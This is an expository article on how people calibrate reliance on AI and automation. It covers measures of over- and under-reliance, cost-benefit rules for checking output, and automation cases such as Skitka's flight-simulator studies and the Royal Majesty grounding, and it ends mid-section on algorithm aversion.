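# Calibrated reliance on AI: why professionals keep control of delegated work, and how often they trust it too much or too little

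## Trust, reliance and how they are measured

A bookkeeper asks an AI system to label each of 100 supplier invoices as an ordinary expense or a long-term asset, because the tax office treats the two differently. She has delegated the sorting but remains answerable for the tax return, so she has to decide which labels to accept. Researchers call it over-reliance if she accepts a wrong label, and under-reliance if she overrules a correct one or redoes by hand a job that the system does better than she does. Calibrated reliance means that she is more willing to accept the label on an invoice when that label is more likely to be right.

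Engineers and psychologists first studied these errors in people who supervised automatic machinery, and much of the vocabulary dates from that work. Experiments with AI advice became common around 2020. Their usual set-up, in which one person gets one recommendation on one question with a known answer, comes from older research on how people take advice from each other. It gives exact measures for tasks like the invoices but fits much less well when the system returns a forty-page report or a program.

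### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, distinguishes trust from reliance, although everyday speech uses "trust" for both the feeling and the act. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which means acting on the system's output or leaving the task to it. To explain how one leads to the other, Lee and See borrowed a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only if circumstances allow. Trust therefore "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

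People can also rely on a system they distrust. In *A Survey of AI Reliance*, Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024) describe a hypothetical judge who distrusts a risk score after a bad experience with it but still bases a sentence on it, because there is no alternative or because the score relieves the judge of some responsibility.

Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found the same combination of low trust and high reliance in real people. They interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, each for over an hour, and had them compare human and AI explanations, some of them wrong, of questions in electrical engineering. The students rated teaching assistants as credible but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They said AI was prone to making up facts, yet used it heavily because it was private and always available. One student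 called it "terrible at math" and also the only option at two in the morning. The interviews show that low trust and high reliance can coexist, but eight students are too few to establish how common this is, and the study relied on their descriptions of their habits rather than logs of what they did.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment with a larger group, found that participants who trusted the AI more followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425), but differences in trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how much people followed it. Participants who trusted the AI less tended to use the underlying evidence more. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a weak substitute for watching what people do. The bookkeeper, for example, may tick "I do not trust this system" but still file its list because the return is due tonight.

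### Misuse, disuse and how trust can miss

In a 1997 paper on automation in general, Parasuraman and Riley named the two errors of reliance, using terms engineers still use. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring or poor decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and they wrote that false alarms commonly cause it. Designers tend to set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. If a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and an alarm that never misses it also sounds wrongly in 1% of the healthy hours, then about ten alarms in eleven are false, and operators learn to ignore them. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for automating a job without regard to the effects on the people left in it, which they attributed to designers and managers. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so operators aren't always to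 blame for these errors.

Whether people misuse or disuse a system depends partly on how well their trust matches the system's abilities. Lee and See described this match with three terms.

Calibration is how closely a person's level of trust matches the AI's reliability. If the AI marks 80% of invoices correctly and the bookkeeper expects about 80%, her trust is well calibrated. She overtrusts it if she expects 99% and distrusts it if she expects 50%.

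Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the system's capability changes. Suppose the system is right on 95% of invoices for stationery and 60% of those for vehicle repairs. A bookkeeper whose confidence drops only from 82% to 78% between the two has poor resolution, even though her average confidence is about right.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. If her trust has high functional specificity, she holds a separate expectation for each kind of invoice, rather than the single opinion of the whole system that marks low functional specificity. If it has high temporal specificity, it also changes from moment to moment, for instance dropping when a batch of blurred scans arrives.

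Good calibration alone does little for a professional. If she knows only that the system is right 80% of the time, she can't tell which 20% of its answers are wrong. The later measures therefore work case by case.

### Four outcomes, and what they leave out

For a question with two possible answers, each piece of advice leads to one of four outcomes:

| | Advice accepted | Advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
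| **AI right** | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| **AI wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct decision |

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out how this table relates to accuracy. The AI's accuracy is the share of cases in its top row. The final accuracy is the share of cases where the person accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the rejections:

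*final accuracy − AI accuracy = share of wrong advice rejected − share of right advice rejected*

A person improves on the AI's accuracy only by rejecting more wrong answers than right ones. This is also why Schoeffer and colleagues object to studies that report accuracy alone. If an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, a person who accepts every answer scores 80. Another who rejects ten wrong answers and ten right ones also scores 80. The two would need quite different help, because the first exercised no judgement while the second was mistaken in half of the rejections.

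When the bookkeeper accepts a wrong mark, this is counted in the table as over-reliance, but she might have made the same mistake without the AI. We can't tell whether the advice misled her unless we know what she thought before she saw it.

### Recording a first answer

The remedy is the judge-advisor system, which comes from advice-taking research. The person answers alone, sees the advice, and then keeps or changes that answer. The initial answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, so there are eight possible patterns.

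Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two ratios on this design. They left out the four patterns in which the first answer and the advice agree. If the bookkeeper writes "expense", the AI answers "expense" and she keeps "expense", nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. The remaining patterns give:

*relative AI reliance = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right*

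*relative self-reliance = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person stood firm ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong*

Both ratios run from 0 to 1. A low first ratio indicates under-reliance, and a low second ratio indicates over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues concede that a perfect score on both is a theoretical limit, since some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could spot.

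When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way, and researchers use the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

If a manager first expects to sell 200 units, the AI forecasts 300 and the manager settles on 240, the manager has moved 40 units across a gap of 100, so the weight of advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the manager adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. The formula also leaves out the true value, so a weight of 0.4 may be far too much or far too little.

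### A hundred invoices

Suppose the bookkeeper sorts all 100 invoices herself before she looks at the AI's list. She keeps her answer when the AI's matches it, and sometimes switches to the AI's answer when they differ.

| Who was right at first | Invoices | What she does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | Keeps her answer | 56 |
| Only the AI | 24 | Switches in 12 | 12 |
| Only the bookkeeper | 14 | Switches in 7 | 7 |
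| Neither | 6 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **75** |

Alone, she would have scored 56 + 14 = 70, and the AI alone would have scored 56 + 24 = 80. If she had followed the AI whenever it was right and kept her own answer otherwise, she would have scored 94, because both were wrong on the other six invoices. Her final score is 75, which is higher than she would have scored without the advice but lower than if she had accepted all the AI's answers. Her relative AI reliance is 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5, and her relative self-reliance is 7 ÷ 14 = 0.5.

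Relative AI reliance is the rate at which a person switches to right advice, and 1 minus relative self-reliance is the rate at which they switch to wrong advice. If the two rates are equal, the person is not distinguishing right advice from wrong. For example, someone who scores 0.5 on both measures switches half the time whether the advice is right or wrong, as they would if they decided by flipping a coin.

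By this test, the results of an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues are less encouraging than they concluded. They asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple text classifier. The classifier was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers picked reviews on which it was right exactly half the time. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance 71.9%. Participants therefore switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice, and mostly kept their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless took the 71.9% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. When the classifier also highlighted the words behind its verdict, participants switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time. This suggests some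 ability to tell the two apart, though the rise in relative AI reliance only just reached statistical significance. Final accuracy was 53.9% without the highlighting and 56.3% with it, and the difference wasn't significant.

### Why agreement is not enough

Many studies report simpler measures, such as the agreement rate (the share of final answers that match the AI's) and the switch rate (how often people change their first answer after seeing the advice). Neither rate accounts for whether the advice was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found each rate in eight of them.

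In the invoice example, an agreement rate of 81% can go with any score from 61 to 89 correct. The bookkeeper's final list matches the AI's on 81 invoices because they agreed on 62 from the start and she switched to the AI's answer on 19. Another bookkeeper who also matched it on 81, but made all 19 switches where the AI was right, would score 89. A third who switched on all 14 disputed invoices where the AI was wrong, and on only five where it was right, would score 61.

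Even studies that count right and wrong advice count it differently. Raees and Papangelis found about ten studies that use the four-outcome table and ten that use the ratios of Schemmer and colleagues. The bookkeeper followed 13 of 20 wrong marks and rejected 12 of 80 right ones. The four-outcome table gives her an over-reliance rate of 65% and an under-reliance rate of 15%, so she seems too trusting. The ratios give 50% for both rates for the same decisions, because they leave out the invoices on which she and the AI already agreed.

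In *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini use a different score, which counts agreement as a success only if the person's confidence rises when both the person and the AI are right, or falls when both are wrong. The bookkeeper could score anywhere from 0.19 to 0.81 on this measure, depending on how sure she felt, so the 0.28 they report across six sets of simulated diagnoses is hard to compare with a ratio from any other study. A claim that "people over-rely on AI in 40% of cases" is likewise hard to interpret without knowing which cases are in the denominator.

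### Relying too often, or on the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two sources of loss when people work with an AI. They may follow it too often or too rarely overall, or they may follow it about as often as is sensible but on the wrong occasions. This distinction resolves a contradiction in the literature. People working with an AI often score below the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more, but researchers find that their most harmful mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should follow it less.

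They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. For the bookkeeper that is 19 out of 38, or 0.5. Then they compare her score with three others:

- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it. Here it is 80.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideally rational person who sees the same information and makes the best use of it. If that information were enough to tell right from wrong every time, the benchmark would be 94, with a reliance level of 24 out of 38, or 0.63.
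- The constrained benchmark is the best score that the rational person could get with the bookkeeper's own reliance level. Nineteen switches, all of them well chosen, give 89.

The five-point drop from 94 to 89 is the reliance loss, which arose because she followed the AI too rarely. The 14-point drop from 89 to 75 is the discrimination loss, which arose because she followed it on the wrong invoices. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between benchmark and baseline, here 14 points, to make studies with different tasks comparable. Because the losses are measured in payoffs, a mistake that barely lowers the payoff adds little to them, whereas a simple count of over-reliance gives every mistake the same weight.

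This calculation depends on the benchmark. Suppose nothing in the invoices indicated where the AI had gone wrong. A rational person would then always follow it and score 80, while anyone who followed it in half the disagreements would expect 75, whichever half they chose. The bookkeeper's five-point shortfall would then be entirely a reliance loss, with no failure of discrimination. The same answers can therefore mean that she should look harder at each invoice or that she should stop overruling the AI, depending on how much a careful person could have seen. In most studies nobody knows this exactly, so Guo and colleagues estimate upper and lower bounds for the benchmark.

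Guo and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments, including one from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, in which Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI about as good as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was optimal, but a rational person who relied on it equally often would have scored almost as well as the benchmark. Nearly all the loss was discrimination loss, which comes from accepting advice on the wrong questions. The main figures use the upper estimate of the benchmark, which assumes the rational person knows which answers were right and so tends to enlarge this loss. Guo and colleagues report that the cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

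Telling people how accurate a system is on average can correct their overall level of reliance, but reducing discrimination loss requires information that varies from case to case, which often means checking the output.

### When checking pays

Verification means testing an output against evidence other than the output itself, as when the bookkeeper opens the original invoice or rings the supplier. It takes time, and most of the answers she checks will turn out to be right. The rule for when it pays is:

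*chance of error × chance that the check finds the error × loss avoided > cost of the check*

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) has a worked case about a financial brief. Checking every line takes 27 minutes, and a missed error means losing ten hours. If the check finds every error, it saves time on average once the chance of an error exceeds 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. If it finds only 60% of errors, that threshold rises to 7.5%. If correcting a detected error takes an hour, catching it saves nine hours instead of ten, and the threshold for a perfect check becomes 5%.

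People can usually choose how thoroughly to check AI work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models checking as a scale on which obvious errors take little effort to find and deeper ones need recalculation, outside sources or an expert. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a formal rule for when to check further. The added effort must not exceed the added chance of detection, times the chance of an error, times the loss. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an error that would waste 600 minutes. A five-minute glance that finds 40% of errors saves 12 minutes on average, and a 25-minute check that finds 90% saves 27. Both are better than not checking, but the glance is the better choice because the longer check takes 20 more minutes and saves only 15 more.

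Under the same model, when work passes through several stages, checking a stage's input catches only inherited errors. Even a perfect input check helps little if the stage often makes new mistakes. When each stage feeds the next, checking also changes how many errors reach later stages, so one has to compare the total cost of whole checking policies instead of applying the rule one stage at a time.

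Trust enters the rule through its first term, because a person who hasn't yet checked has only an expectation to go on. Suppose checking an invoice takes five minutes and finds any error, while a wrong mark that gets through takes up 30 minutes later. Checking then saves time on average if the chance of error is above one in six. A bookkeeper who knows only that the system errs on 20% of invoices should check all 100. One who knows that it errs on 5% of the stationery invoices and 40% of the vehicle repair invoices can leave the stationery unchecked. Her trust saves hours of checking because it is calibrated to each type of invoice rather than only to the average.

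Whether to delegate a task at all depends on how much effort checking takes compared with doing the work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which deals with regulated firms, argues that AI is worth using even with full review when checking takes far less effort than producing, as in pulling figures out of forms, but not when checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding, as in work that is mostly judgement.

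### Reports, programs and conversations

The first-answer design asks people to do the work before they see the machine's version. This suits an experiment but largely defeats the purpose of delegation, since a bookkeeper who must sort every invoice first saves no work. Schoeffer and colleagues similarly object that many real decisions include no independent human answer, and that people who have committed to one may be reluctant to change it. If they are, the design itself causes some of the under-reliance it measures.

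With a long text or a program there is usually no first answer to record, because people rarely write their own version before seeing the AI's. The output is also seldom entirely right or wrong. A report may contain forty statements, of which 37 are correct, two are doubtful and one cites a source that doesn't exist. A reader who keeps the argument, cuts the doubtful statements and misses the false source has relied on the system both well and badly, which doesn't fit any single cell of the four-outcome table.

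Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, attribute the difficulty of measuring reliance to three features of language models. First, people use them in rounds of prompting and revision, so the model's influence builds gradually and extends to how people frame the question. Second, people can rely on a word, a sentence or a whole line of reasoning. Third, people use the same system for tasks such as career advice, which have no agreed standard of correctness. They give the example of a user who accepts the model's argument for an option but doesn't choose that option, which would count as a rejection in agreement rates.

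Suggested measures include how much of an output people adopt and whether they open the sources or ask follow-up questions. These behaviors are observable, but someone who pastes in an entire output may have checked every word first. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out a similar limit in chat records, which show what users type next but mostly leave out what they believe or later decide.

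Ibrahim and colleagues' more ambitious proposal is to judge reliance by outcomes, so that over-reliance means relying on the model and not getting the result one wanted. This works for long outputs, but luck can affect the result. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker in fog who follows an AI's correct advice about which path is shorter. A storm breaks, the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips and is hurt. The hiker over-relied if judged by outcome, but relied correctly according to the four-outcome table. Neither measure identifies the mistake, which was that nobody asked whether the hiker should be looking for the shorter path.

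Benk and Sokol conclude that trust calibration suits "small-world" problems, where the options, the possible results and the standard of success are all settled in advance. They argue that the framework of Guo and colleagues has the same limit, because it needs known payoffs and an optimal benchmark. They seem right about this limit, and the invoice example falls within it. However, they offer no score for problems outside it, only a distinction between helping someone choose, helping them pick a strategy and helping them work out what the decision is about.

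Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Few participants had a professional reputation at stake or years of practice to help them notice a wrong answer.

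## Plant operators, pilots and ships' officers supervising automation

Plant operators, pilots and ships' officers have supervised automatic equipment for decades. They give a controller a continuous job, such as holding a temperature or a course, then watch it and take over if something goes wrong. The controller may work correctly for months, and instruments usually show what it is doing. These conditions make checking easier than it is for most users of AI, yet people still miss failures.

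### The pasteurisation plant

Around 1990, John Lee, Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray studied this work with a simulated pasteurisation plant. The operator pumped juice or milk through a heat exchanger and had to keep it within a narrow temperature range. The plant recirculated liquid that was too cool and discarded liquid that was too hot. In Lee and Moray's version, operators could run the liquid pump, steam pump and steam heater by hand or leave each to an automatic controller, and could switch at any time. The researchers introduced faults, such as a pump that ran faster or slower than its setting, and asked the operators after each run how much they trusted the system.

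In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, trust fell after a fault and recovered only gradually over later runs. It partly recovered even while a fault persisted, as operators learned to compensate for it. Lee and Moray fitted an equation in which trust depends on trust in the previous run, how well the plant performs and whether a fault occurs. If 60% of any loss of trust carries over to the next run, a fault that lowers trust by three points on a ten-point scale still leaves it 1.8 points lower one run later and about 1.1 points lower the run after that.

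Muir and Moray (1996) found in *Trust in automation. Part II* that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a pump spread to the pump's other function but not to separate equipment, so trust had some of the functional specificity described by Lee and See. Operators watched the automation less closely the more they trusted it.

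How trust develops is less certain. Muir and Moray concluded that trust rests first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did.

Trust alone didn't explain when operators switched to manual control. Lee and Moray (1994) also asked operators how confident they were in running the plant by hand. In general, operators used the automatic controllers when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and took over when their self-confidence was higher. Trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias towards manual or automatic control together accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in the use of the three controllers.

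The same fault can therefore lead two people to act differently. Suppose two operators both rate their trust in a controller at 8 out of 10, but one rates her own skill at 5 and the other at 7. A fault lowers their trust to 6, so the first operator leaves the controller on and the second takes over. Either could be making a mistake, because comparing trust with self-confidence leads to a good decision only if both ratings are accurate. An operator who overrates her own skill will reject a controller that outperforms her, while one who underrates it will keep using a bad controller.

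### Omission and commission errors

People who work with an automated aid can make two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid didn't flag it. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka also described in *Automation*, a report to NASA. In a simple flight simulation, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could fail but the gauges and map were always right.

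Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the results as a warning about modern cockpits. Yet the students with the aid did better overall:

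| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **88.7** | **83.7** |

The group without the aid scores six on the last kind of event because it received no wrong instructions. The aid therefore gained its users about 11 correct responses and lost them about six. If people behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would stop helping overall once it failed on roughly one event in five. This calculation counts every event equally, however, although missing an engine fire is worse than making 11 radio calls late.

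The students obeyed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability, which they put at about 82% on average when it was 94%. Their errors therefore didn't come from too high an opinion of the aid. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions tended to obey fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Those who made the most commission errors tended to feel that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task (0.66).

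In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students working alone or in pairs. Neither having a second crew member nor adding the word "verify" to each instruction made a significant difference to either kind of error. Teaching students about these errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors.

Professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and these pilots may simply be more careful people.

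In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices become complacent about automation, mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't cure this complacency. They concluded that automation bias also affects experts and teams, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. Skitka's second experiment suggests that the right kind of training can still reduce the bias. Such training cut commission errors by about a third, although the trained students still obeyed 43% of the wrong instructions.

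### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs a voyage on which the crew made both kinds of error. The cruise ship left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot followed a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current.

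Within an hour, the cable to the GPS antenna began to separate from its connector. By 13:12 the receiver had lost its satellite signal for the rest of the voyage and had switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the officers' console. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's engineers hadn't programmed it to read that mark, because they expected a receiver that had lost its signal to send blank data. The ship drifted slowly west-south-west while the map at the console showed it on course.

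At about 18:45 the next day, the chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The echo probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles from the entrance buoy. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy itself, but he told the captain that the ship had passed the entrance buoy.

The second officer took over at 20:00. His lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket and not normally visible from the shipping lanes. He took no action. At 20:42 a fishing crew radioed a cruise ship at a position well to the west of the lanes. The call conveyed no urgency, and the NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer didn't respond. He never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Soon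 after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the officer again did nothing. At 22:25 the ship ran aground, 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The officers had been checking the ship's position throughout the voyage, but mostly against information that came from the failed receiver or shared its inputs:

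| Source | Independent of the GPS receiver? | What the officers did |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly positions on the chart | No | Copied them from the receiver |
| Map on the radar screen | No | Believed it over buoys and lights |
| Position alarm | Not once the satellites were lost | Took its silence as reassurance |
| Loran-C, a land-based radio system | Yes | Made no deliberate comparison |
| Depth sounder | Yes | Left its alarm at 0 metres instead of 3 |
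| Radar | Yes | Cut the range from 12 miles to 6 on the last watch |
| Buoys, lights and water | Yes | Misidentified them or did not act |

The position alarm compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's dead reckoning. Once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning too, both calculations used the same compass and speed readings, so they matched however far the ship drifted. If the depth alarm had been at its usual setting, it might have given the second officer 40 minutes' warning. He would also have seen Nantucket on the radar if he had used the 12-mile range.

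The chief officer testified that he had compared GPS with Loran-C that afternoon and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately compared them, because a comparison should have made the actual gap obvious. He may have been sincere, since Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not appeared.

The NTSB gave several reasons why nobody made the independent checks. The GPS had worked well for more than three years. Earlier interruptions had usually set off the loud position alarm and made the map jump, so officers had learned to wait for the alarm instead of reading the small letters on the receiver. The map was also more vivid than a distant light. None of the officers had taken a formal course on the system, and the second officer had learned it in three weeks on the job. The NTSB blamed the officers' over-reliance,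 the second officer's inaction, the cruise line's training and the design of the equipment.

### Rare hard cases and lost practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described much of this problem twelve years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Automation therefore makes the difficult parts of the operator's job harder while removing the easy ones.

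An operator who takes over from automation needs skill at the controls, which fades without use. They also need to know how the plant behaves, which people remember by using that knowledge and seeing the results, and what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a sense of the plant's current state, whereas someone responding to an alarm may have to act at once. Operators usually take over when conditions are abnormal, so they need more skill than usual even though they have had less practice.

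Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that after about half an hour, even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Managers may require operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, as the ship's officers did every hour. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it's also unclear how the operator could judge those decisions.

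Bainbridge's remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automatic systems that "fail obviously". A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended that operators also practise general problem-solving strategies. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

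At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Bainbridge thought people want to keep control because skill gives them status and the assurance that they could take over if they had to, while a job reduced to monitoring combines boredom with heavy responsibility.

Her paper is a short argument that draws on scattered studies, and it doesn't measure how fast skills fade. She suspected that the first automated plants were relying on people who had learned to run them by hand, a chance later operators would not have. The grounding of the Royal Majesty supports what she wrote about monitoring more than what she wrote about lost skill. The second officer had spotted the buoys by eye and on radar on earlier trips, and reading a second receiver took no special skill.

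### How often should an operator check?

Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to calling operators complacent for missing a failure. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that doing so blames the operator for what may be the fault of poor system design. An operator with several instruments can't watch them all at once, so even the best pattern of checking will miss some failures.

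Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for ten seconds and the operator looks at that gauge every 40 seconds. She will miss three faults in four. If looking more often would lose more on the other instruments than it gained on this one, 40 seconds is the right interval, and she is not complacent however many faults she misses. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often she should have looked and show that she looked less often. This applies the rule for when checking is worthwhile to a person with many things to check.

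Skitka's experiment doesn't fully meet this standard, because it counted missed events rather than glances. But students without the aid missed only 3% of the same events, and students with it did no better at the joystick task and reported no less effort. This suggests that the students with the aid checked too little, since they don't seem to have used the attention they saved for anything the experiment measured.

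Attention itself is easier to assess with a model of the best checking pattern. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied such a model to earlier data from a flight simulation and found that people with consistently reliable automation monitored less well, by the model's measure, than others. This comparison is better evidence of complacency than a count of missed failures, though it depends on how heavily a missed failure counts in the model relative to neglect of the other tasks.

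The Royal Majesty's officers already went to the chart room every hour to copy the GPS position, and the Loran-C receiver was there too. If reading it took one minute and a failure like this one happened on one voyage in 1,000, skipping the hourly check would save about 40 minutes of an officer's time per voyage but cost $7,000 on average. The officers checked too little by any reasonable standard, but Moray and Inagaki's point about design also applies, because with a continuous alarm they would have learned of the fault on the first afternoon.

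Alberdi et al. (2009) raised a related objection to the term "over-reliance". They argued that it leads organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address all the reasons people miss unflagged problems.

### From instruments to text and code

Both kinds of error can occur with AI that writes text or code. A manager who reads an AI summary of a contract makes an omission error if she misses a dangerous clause the summary left out, and a commission error if she acts on a clause the summary got wrong. Independent checks are needed here too. A model's review of its own answer may catch slips, but if the answer rests on a false premise, the review may rest on it as well, much as the ship's alarm compared two estimates based on the same readings.

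*AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's blog series, applies Bainbridge's argument to office workers who monitor AI agents. Bainbridge's advice that systems should fail obviously is harder to follow with these agents, because an invented source in an AI report can look exactly like a real one. The ship's receiver at least displayed two letters when it lost the satellites. Her doubt about whether people can judge a computer's decisions also applies when an agent writes a program faster than anyone can read it.

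The figures from the simulators don't carry over to checking AI work. Skitka's students could check an instruction by glancing at a gauge they knew was right, while checking a legal argument can take hours and may be inconclusive. Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies to people watching a display where almost nothing happens, whereas someone editing an AI draft is reading actively and may find several errors on a page. Deciding how often to check also requires a reasonably stable failure rate. The ship's officers had years to learn how their receiver behaved, but AI companies replace their models every few months, and a new version may make different mistakes.

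## Forecasters who reject an algorithm that beats them

The officers of the Royal Majesty and Skitka's students followed their equipment when they should have checked it. Many forecasters make the opposite error and rely on their own judgment even when a simple formula would forecast better.

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in 1954 that compared people's predictions with those of statistical formulas, on subjects including academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better. Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour in 2000 and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* puts the advantage in one review at 0.12 standard deviations, which is small but consistent. A formula weighs each piece of information the same way every time and people don't, so several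 scholars have proposed that people choose the information and formulas combine it. Simple diagnostic rules in medicine often do no better than a doctor's judgement, but professionals have been slow to use formulas even where they are more accurate. When Vrieze and Grove surveyed 183 clinical psychologists in 2009, only 31% used formulas for their predictions.

### Watching the model make mistakes

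Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, suspected that people abandon a formula after seeing it make mistakes. In the first of their five experiments, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read the files of real past applicants, which included test scores and work experience, and predicted how each student had ranked among classmates on a mix of grades, reputation and later career. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same kind of data.

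One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answer after each. Another group saw the model's 15 forecasts and the right answers, a third saw both sets, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count in ten paid rounds, with $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average and the participants' own $1.38, so people who chose their own forecasts gave up about 22% of the bonus they could expect.

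People who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who hadn't. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was 3.04 among those who skipped the practice and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and themselves chose the human forecasts.

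Some of these choices were reasonable, because about a third of the people who saw both sets of forecasts had done at least as well as the model during practice. The test statistics imply a correlation of about 0.38 between seeing both sets and rejecting the model. Excluding the people who did at least as well as the model lowers it to about 0.29, so the effect remains among those who had watched the model beat them.

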